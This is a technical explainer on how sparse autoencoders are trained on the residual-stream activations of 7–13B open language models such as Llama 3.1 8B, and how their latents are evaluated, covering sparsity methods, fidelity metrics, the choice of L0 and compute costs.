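# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of 7–13B open language models: how they are trained and how their features are validated

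## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger network to help interpret it. In a language model, an activation is a list of numbers that the model computes partway through processing text. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something the model represents, such as French text or an unclosed parenthesis. The few directions active at a given word would then describe in readable terms what the model represents there.

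### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a typical model for this work. The "8B" stands for its 8 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Meta trained the model to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters of English text per token.

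Each token first becomes a vector, in this model a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through 32 layers. A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of a layer as two additions, which in simplified form are:

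x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. This view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, after layer 16, the stream at a given position is the token's original vector plus sixteen attention outputs and sixteen MLP outputs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the stream is therefore the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Anything later layers use from earlier ones must be in these vectors, so they are an obvious thing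 to try to decompose.

### Directions rather than coordinates

The stream's 4,096 coordinates are a poor place to look for meaning. If we rotated everything the blocks add to the stream, and undid the rotation wherever a block reads from it, the model would give exactly the same outputs with completely different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis non-privileged, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours the coordinate axes over any other directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which two properties start on separate axes. After the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds to both properties, although no information is lost.

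Rotation cannot fully explain the mixtures, because they also occur in the neurons inside an MLP, where the architecture does favour the axes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

SAEs rest on two assumptions about what lies behind such mixtures. One is that the model represents each feature as a direction. A feature, for now, is any property that the model itself represents, and the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

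x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The other is superposition, meaning that there are many more features than dimensions, but only a few are active at once. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two directions drawn at random in this space typically have a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) of about 1/64 in size. Because of these small overlaps, an active feature looks like faint activity in many others. If features are rare, the overlapping ones seldom occur together and a network can filter out the interference.

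Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They gave a very small network five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how far results from such toy models carry over to real networks. Researchers still dispute how well superposition describes large models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent findings that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

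### The encoder, the decoder and an example by hand

If the two assumptions hold, the task is to recover the unknown directions from activations alone. An SAE attempts this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

h = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D h + c

Here x is the activation, and h is a much longer list with one number for each latent, or unit of the SAE. Row j of the matrix E is the encoder direction of latent j. The encoder takes the dot product of x and that direction, adds a bias from b, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function). A latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder multiplies the value of each latent j by its decoder direction, column j of D, and adds the results to a constant vector c. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, and the difference x − x̂ is the error term.

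Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that x̂ is close to x while few latents are active. The loss function sets the balance between these two goals. The language model's weights stay fixed, and training uses no labels for what the latents should represent.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B, which has the same vector size as Llama 3.1 8B. They used an expansion factor of 32, meaning 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, which gives a dictionary width of 131,072. At that width, E and D together hold about 1.07 billion numbers. The team set L0, the average number of latents active on a token, at values from 80 to 320.

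The arithmetic is easier to follow in a plane. Suppose that a model's activations had only two coordinates and that it represented three features there, at angles of 120 degrees, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse:

- French text: (1, 0)
- legal text: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dates: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose also that training has gone perfectly. The SAE has three latents with exactly these encoder and decoder directions, and its biases are zero.

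A French passage with strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference, and ReLU removes them, so only the French latent fires, with the value 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which matches the original activation exactly. Each of the three features can be reconstructed this way at any strength when it is active alone, so two dimensions can hold three features.

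A French contract might have French at strength 2 and legal text at strength 1. Its activation is (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the French latent fires, and too weakly, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) and the error term is (0, 0.87). The legal latent does not fire on this legal text, although its direction is correct. If all three features have equal strength, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder could distinguish that passage from one with none of the features. Using two dimensions exaggerates the problem, because directions in a plane overlap far more than directions in 4,096 dimensions need to. But the example shows that recovering the features depends heavily on their rarely being active together, and that a latent with the correct direction can still fail to fire when it should.

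### From small models to 7–13 billion parameters

Two papers established the method for language models in 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In October, Bricken and colleagues applied it to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer.

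Much of the later work uses open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for practical reasons. Training an SAE requires the model's activations, which anyone who downloads the weights can compute, but a company that sells access only to a model's text does not provide them. Models of this size are also capable enough to have behaviours worth explaining, such as following instructions or declining a request. In the Llama Team's tests, the instruction-tuned 8B model scored 69.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 70.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and was slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics. A university group can also manage the computation, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor for each SAE. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, has vectors four times as long as the 8B model's, so an SAE with the same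 expansion factor would have sixteen times as many weights, and running the model itself would take more computation too.

### Latents, features and five different claims

The French latent in the example above matched a feature by construction. In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so "latent" and "feature" need separate meanings. A latent is a part of the SAE, with an encoder direction and a decoder direction, while a feature belongs to the language model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) make the same distinction.

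Much of the literature does not distinguish an SAE's units from the concepts a model uses. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the units of its SAE "features" and defines features as the internal concepts a model uses to generate output. This assumes that the units correspond to those concepts, which ought to be established by evidence. The term "feature" is hard to define even without SAEs. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the third but admitted that it was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues declined to decide whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the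 fact.

So when someone reports that an SAE has found a feature for X, the report can mean at least five things:

1. A written description, "X", predicts on which text the latent fires.
2. The latent fires on the cases of a concept X that somebody defined independently of the SAE, and on little else.
3. Other SAEs contain the same latent, whether they began from different random weights or have larger or smaller dictionaries.
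4. Removing or strengthening the latent's contribution changes the model's output in the way that X would lead one to expect.
5. The direction is a unit of the model's own computation, something that earlier layers produce and later layers use as X.

A description can fit a latent fairly well even when the latent misses many instances of the concept described. Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that could be described as "apostrophes", since most of the tokens it fired on were apostrophes, especially at its higher values. But other latents covered the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't", so anyone using this one as an apostrophe detector would miss many cases. As expected, removing it mainly lowered the score of "s", the token that completes "let's".

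Recurrence is ambiguous because "the same latent" can mean one with the same decoder direction or one that fires on the same occasions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when reconstruction is perfect, two latents can share a direction and never fire together, or fire in exact proportion and have perpendicular directions.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. An effect on the output is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a model can respond to a push along a direction that it does not ordinarily use as a unit. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on their own six-level scale and reserve the top level for accounts that correctly predict the results of changes they were not fitted to. They warn that one level does not necessarily imply the next.

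In the plane with three features, a latent can also have an accurate description but no effect on the model's output. Suppose every later block uses only the vertical coordinate of the activation. The French latent, whose direction is (1, 0), still fires on every passage that is simply French, and the description "French text" is always correct for those passages. But setting the latent to zero moves the activation only horizontally, so the later blocks receive the same input and the output doesn't change at all.

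Ordinary SAE training doesn't rule this out, because its loss compares the reconstruction with the activation and doesn't depend on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because effects on the output can then serve as a check that training has not already used. Something like the invented case does occur in practice. Goodfire found that changing some latents in an SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct steered the model reliably, while changing very similar-looking ones had little or no effect. It conjectured that the model spreads some features over several layers, so that an SAE on one layer captures only part of the direction and later layers supply the rest unchanged.

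## The training objective and the ways of enforcing sparsity

The loss that an SAE minimises in training adds the error of the reconstruction to a penalty for using many latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(h)

The first term is the squared length of the error x − x̂. In the second, S(h) is a measure of how active the latents are, and the coefficient λ sets how much it counts relative to accuracy. Each training step computes the gradient of this loss, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step on successive batches of activations, often 2,048 or 4,096 tokens at a time.

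The natural choice for S would be the number of active latents, whose average over tokens is L0, but gradient descent can't minimize a count directly. Lowering a latent's value from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change the count, so the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to determine which latents to switch off. Most SAE variants are different ways of solving this problem.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

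The SAEs of 2023 replaced the count of active latents with the sum of the latents' values, the L1 norm. The gradient of this penalty pushes every active latent down at the same rate, λ, while the reconstruction error counteracts this for latents that improve the reconstruction. A latent that ReLU sets to zero on a token receives no gradient from that token.

The penalty produces sparsity, but it also distorts the values that survive. Suppose that a single feature is active with strength x, and that one latent has exactly the right decoder direction, with length 1. If the latent's value is z, the loss is

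(x − z)² + λz

Its derivative, −2(x − z) + λ, is zero at

z = x − λ/2

With x = 3 and λ = 1, the best value is z = 2.5, which has a loss of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, while an exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 3 = 3. A feature of strength 1 also loses 0.5, which is half its size, and a feature weaker than 0.5 is set to zero, because ReLU rules out negative values. The penalty is meant to remove weak activity, but it also has the unwanted side effect of making all other activity too small, which researchers call shrinkage.

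The derivation assumed a decoder direction of length 1, which training has to enforce. If the direction could grow to length 10, the latent could take the value 0.3 instead of 3 and produce the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. Bricken and colleagues therefore rescaled every decoder direction to length 1 during training. A later recipe from Anthropic lets the lengths vary but multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty, so lengthening the direction and shrinking the latent to match no longer reduces the penalty.

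### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an L1 SAE determines whether each latent is active and estimates how strongly. Only the first of these needs a sparsity penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. In a Gated SAE, each latent's value is the product of a gate, which is 0 or 1, and a magnitude. Both use the same encoder direction, with a different scale and bias, so the design adds only two numbers per latent.

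A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has the same problem as a count, since small changes to its weights usually change nothing. The loss therefore works on the gate's pre-activation, the number that the encoder computes before the jump. It has three terms:

1. the squared error of the ordinary reconstruction;
2. an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gates' pre-activations;
3. the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses those same positive parts as if they were the latents' values.

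The third term raises a gate's pre-activation when its latent would help to reconstruct the activation. Without this term, only the penalty would train the gates, and it would lower their pre-activations. The second reconstruction suffers from shrinkage, so it uses a frozen copy of the decoder to keep its gradients from altering the dictionary.

The extra reconstruction adds 50% to the computation in each training step, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. On models up to Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable fidelity. Raters who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from found latents from both kinds similarly interpretable.

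Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE trained on a one-layer model, froze its directions and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE. So the L1 penalty seems to damage the learned directions as well as the activation values, and rescaling can't repair the directions.

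### TopK and BatchTopK

Another solution is to drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024) does this with the TopK function, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and gradients pass only through the k latents that were kept.

Without an L1 term, nothing causes shrinkage. Gao and colleagues checked this by holding the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the latent values that best reconstructed each activation. In ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, but TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Using these values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two kinds of SAE, much as in the Gated experiment.

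TopK is also easier to configure. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which covers SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and two smaller models, sets k directly to each of six targets between 50 and 820. For the L1 and Gated SAEs, it has to try a range of penalty coefficients and measure the resulting L0.

The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the kB largest pre-activations across a batch of B tokens, so each token gets k latents only on average. The table shows the effect on two tokens and four latents, together with JumpReLU, which is described next.

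| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 2, 0.3, 0.2, −2 |
| ReLU | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a value of 1 on token A but keeps a value of 0.3 on token B. BatchTopK also keeps four values in total, but it picks the four largest across the batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK is equivalent to using a separate penalty strength for each token, and BatchTopK to using one strength for the whole batch.

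During BatchTopK training, whether a latent fires on a token depends partly on which other tokens are in the batch. This would make the finished SAE awkward to use, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection after training. In the version described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a latent fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds a single threshold θ, estimated from the selections made during training. In the example, any θ between 0.3 and 1 gives the same result as the batch selection.

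An SAE trained at one value of k may not work at another. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Adding a second loss term at 4k, with an eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at k itself. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five SAE variants, including HierarchicalTopK, which also trains one SAE for several values of k.

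### JumpReLU

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, whereas a BatchTopK SAE ends up with one threshold for all its latents. Below the threshold τ, the latent's value is zero, and above it, the pre-activation passes through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. This penalty causes no shrinkage because it does not depend on how large the active latents are.

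Both the jump and the count lack a usable gradient, so training substitutes an approximate one, a technique called straight-through estimation. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the approximation from Anthropic's version of the method. Training treats the derivative of the latent's value with respect to the threshold τ as −τ/ε if the pre-activation is within ε/2 of τ, and as zero otherwise. With τ = 1.5 and ε = 0.2, only pre-activations between 1.4 and 1.6 affect the threshold. In this range, a small shift in the threshold would switch the latent on or off.

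Anthropic's version also replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function that levels off. With a decoder direction of length 1 and the usual setting, a latent with value h adds tanh(4h) to the penalty. A value of 0.1 adds 0.38, while values of 1 and 3 both add about 1. The penalty's gradient therefore pushes weak activations towards zero and hardly affects strong ones.

*Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than Gated or TopK SAEs at the same L0 on Gemma 2 9B. Gao's team had earlier found that TopK SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model. JumpReLU and BatchTopK now seem about equally good. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained both on artificial activations built from known features, and the two scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well their latents matched those features.

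### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE changes what the latents have to reconstruct and can use any of the sparsity rules above. It addresses a problem with large dictionaries, where several narrow latents may replace a general one, or a general latent may stop firing on cases that a narrower latent covers.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and trains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the latents that follow it. With nested widths of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the loss would be

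‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₀₀₀‖²

where x̂₁₀₀₀ uses only the first 1,000 latents, and so on. The first 1,000 latents receive gradients from all three terms, and the last 12,000 only from the third. If an early latent for punctuation left commas to a specialised latent near the end, the first two reconstructions would have no latent for commas. This favours general latents early in the order and specific ones later. The widths can stay the same throughout training or vary at random from batch to batch.

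The full dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations less accurately. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs explained less of the variance than BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs, although their latents matched the known features best. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the ordering of latents does not guarantee that the same ones will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

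### Dead latents

All these methods can leave part of the dictionary unused. A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction, so the basic loss cannot revive it. In Gao's experiments, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents in 2024, of which only 12 million were live.

Gao and colleagues found two effective remedies. One is to start each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

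1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error e = x − x̂ that the live latents leave on the current token.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to build a reconstruction ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

Dead latents therefore receive a gradient towards reconstructing what the rest of the SAE misses. This adds about 10% to the computation. In the team's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses nearly the same loss on GPT-2 and Mistral, but treats the error e as a frozen target so that the live latents cannot reduce the auxiliary loss by changing e.

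Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe handles dead latents with a small penalty on the distance between each one's pre-activation and its threshold. The penalty raises the pre-activation until the latent fires, whether or not it fires on something the reconstruction is missing.

The count of dead latents depends on how many tokens a latent can go without activating before researchers call it dead. A latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead under a 10-million-token rule, although it might represent a real feature. A low count shows that the SAE is using its capacity, but a revived latent may not correspond to any feature.

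### Scores for the fit

The raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between models and layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x‖² − ‖mean of x‖²)

The denominator of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the variance of the activations, which equals the mean squared error from always guessing the mean activation. Suppose the activations have a mean squared length of 500, their mean vector has a squared length of 100, and the SAE's mean squared error is 80. The variance is 400, so the FVU is 0.20 and the explained variance is 0.80. Dividing by 500 instead would give 0.16, making the same SAE look better. FVU can also mislead when a few very large coordinates account for most of the variance.

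A small error can still do damage if it falls on something that later layers use, and a large one can be harmless if it doesn't. Loss recovered measures the damage directly. Researchers run the language model three times on the same text: normally, with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero. They record the next-token loss each time and compute

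loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − clean loss) / (zero-ablation loss − clean loss)

With a clean loss of 2.0, a zero-ablation loss of 12.0 and a spliced loss of 2.2, the score is 1 − 0.2/10 = 98%, yet perplexity rises by about 22%, from e^2.0 = 7.4 to e^2.2 = 9.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A score of 90% would mean a spliced loss of 3.0 and a perplexity 2.7 times the original.

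The scores look good because setting the residual stream to zero is an extremely weak baseline. It deletes everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction does far better. Gao's SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but the spliced model's loss was what one would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The increase in loss, 0.2 in the example, is more informative than the percentage, and a paper that gives only the percentage should at least report the zero-ablation loss.

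Neither score measures whether the latents are the right ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four of the variants on models including Qwen3-8B and found that good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible direction, reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, and reveal nothing about the model's structure.

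### Choosing L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE learns wrong latents if its L0, the number of active latents, is wrong. Papers on new SAE variants usually compare them by plotting reconstruction error against L0. These plots make the choice of L0 look like a matter of preference between fewer active latents, which are easier to read, and more, which reconstruct more accurately.

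An example with two perpendicular features and an SAE that may use only one latent per token illustrates their argument. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs. If the two latents match the two features exactly, the SAE reconstructs the first feature perfectly when it occurs alone but misses one feature when both occur, so the expected squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, so that it combines the first and second features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error to 0.308 when the first feature is alone but lowers it to 0.077 when both are present. The expected error falls to 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154.

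The error in this example falls further, to zero, if the first latent stays correct and the second points halfway between the two features. The second latent then represents the combination of the two features, and no latent represents the second feature alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, for a simplified TopK SAE without biases, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error whenever some inputs have more than k active features, so training moves away from it.

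They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the correct dictionary would therefore have looked worse than the wrong one.

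A latent mixed in a positive amount of the features that tended to occur with its own and a negative amount of those that tended not to. In a smaller experiment, this mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated, even though uncorrelated features still sometimes occur together, which is all the proof requires. The biases of a trained SAE may explain the difference, since they can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

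Nobody knows how many features are truly active in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign of the right L0. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of them should be lowest near the right L0. This held on the artificial data. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents to detect labelled concepts worked best around that point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at 200 to 250, whereas most of the publicly released SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

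This is good evidence that a very low L0 harms an SAE, but it doesn't establish the best L0 for larger models. Both language models in the study have well under 7 billion parameters, and the best L0 also depends on dictionary width. When the authors gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. On some layers the similarity curve is almost flat over a wide range, and the authors recommend using it mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

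A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2b, some BatchTopK latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, performed better at high L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 made latents fire on more of the occurrences of their features, but also more often when the features were absent. So even when the features are known, the best L0 depends partly on whether missed features or false activations matter more.

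Methods for setting L0 automatically are still immature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss two earlier proposals. The minimum-description-length method selects the SAE width and sparsity that encode the activations most compactly, but it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, so it cannot select an L0 at a given width. Approximate-feature-activation SAEs add latents on each token until their combined length approaches that of the activation, which tends to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

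The pair also tried adjusting L0 during training based on the similarity between decoder directions. L0 has to start high and come down, because in their experiments an SAE that began with too low an L0 never fully recovered, even after they raised it to the correct value. The method worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The controller in *SynthSAEBench* only adjusts the penalty coefficient until an L1 or JumpReLU SAE reaches a target L0, which the researcher still has to choose.

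*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which works with image models, keeps TopK but adds a sparsity penalty after an initial period of training. It chooses the penalty's strength by how consistently each latent responds to one kind of image, as long as reconstruction gets no worse. For a 7–13B language model, the safest approach at present is to train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare them on a task whose score is not determined by reconstruction error.

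## Training on 7–13B models: data, width, cost and released dictionaries

Training an SAE on an 8B model starts with running the model over a large amount of text to produce the activations the SAE learns from. The text limits which features the dictionary can contain, and the resources needed to produce and move the activations limit its width. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, is a good example of such a run.

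### A training run step by step

The team sampled text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens and put the start-of-text token in front. They then ran the frozen model on it and saved the residual stream after the chosen layer. Each document gave up to about a thousand training vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Some of these vectors are better left out of training. He and colleagues drop the ones at the start-of-text and end-of-text tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, also filters out extremely long vectors. In Qwen3-8B these occur mostly at the first token of a sequence. A few of them can dominate training because the loss uses the squared error. If one vector in a batch of 4,096 is 100 times as long as the others, and the SAE makes the same relative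 error on all of them, that vector accounts for 71% of the loss. Such vectors can also distort evaluation scores.

Activations from the same document resemble each other, so a batch of neighbouring positions has less variety than its size suggests. He et al. therefore collect activations in a buffer and draw random batches from it. When training has used half the buffer, they refill it and reshuffle everything. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum et al. (2024) shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a more thorough shuffle would make little difference, but they didn't test this.

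The next step is to put the activations on a standard scale. Their typical length can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a sparsity penalty that suits one layer could be far too weak or too strong for another. He and colleagues multiply all activations from a layer by one constant that makes their average length 64, the square root of 4,096. Lieberum and colleagues scale the mean squared length to 1. If training divided the activations by C, multiplying the finished SAE's biases and thresholds by C lets it work on the raw activations with the same encoder and decoder directions.

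Each training step uses a small batch of activations (4,096 in Gemma Scope), and most teams introduce sparsity gradually. Zhengfu He and colleagues used TopK and lowered k from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. When they started at 50, some latents didn't begin to fire until about a third of the way through. Both runs reached the same final error, but the gradual one got there faster. After training, they replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, which hardly changed the reconstruction.

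*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adds a short final training stage for a few of its SAEs. In this stage, the loss also compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction, to encourage latents that matter for the model's predictions. Because these SAEs are trained partly on their effect on the model's output, that effect is no longer an independent check on them.

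The last step is to check how often the latents fire. He et al. accept about 10% of latents not firing in 100,000 tokens, and they want fewer than 2% to fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. At an L0 of 50, the average latent in their smaller dictionary of 32,768 fires about 150 times in 100,000 tokens, so a latent that doesn't fire in that sample fires very rarely, if at all. It may still not be dead by the much stricter rule of Gao et al., which requires 10 million tokens without firing.

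Goodfire chose the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty for its first Llama 3 SAE, partly because TopK and JumpReLU seemed to produce some latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU and added a penalty on such latents, which eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

### Memory, computation and storage

A dictionary of 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 dimensions has

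65,536 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 537 million weights

in its encoder and decoder. At four bytes each, they take up 2.1 GB. Training also has to hold a gradient for every weight and two running averages that the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps, which brings the total to 8.6 GB. The 8B language model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so both fit on one large graphics processor.

Producing the activations can take more computation than training the SAE on them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. This gives 3.2 billion operations per token for this SAE and 16 billion for the language model, or about 8 billion if the run stops at the middle layer. An SAE with a million latents would need about 52 billion operations per token, more than the language model.

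Activations can be stored and reused, but they take up far more space than the text. Each token's activation has 4,096 numbers, or 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number, so 500 million tokens need 4.1 terabytes for a single layer. He et al. instead generated activations during training and discarded them after use. They report that this makes it possible to train an SAE on an 8B model with a single A100 graphics processor. However, training another SAE of a different width on the same layer requires generating the same activations again.

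Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead stored activations on disk, at four bytes a number. For 8 billion tokens of Gemma 2 9B, this took about 100 terabytes per layer and location, and the whole project took about 20,000 terabytes. By their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs with new settings. But each training job on Gemma 2 9B had to read more than a gigabyte per second from disk, and they note that generating activations during training is better for groups without such storage. It's also better for anyone who knows in advance exactly which SAEs to train.

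Few papers state how long training took. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, training one SAE on eight billion tokens (about 1.95 million batches) would take about 24 hours if nothing else slowed it down. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours on a single A100 at the same width. The full Gemma Scope suite contains over 2,000 SAEs for three models, counting the different sparsity levels separately, and took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

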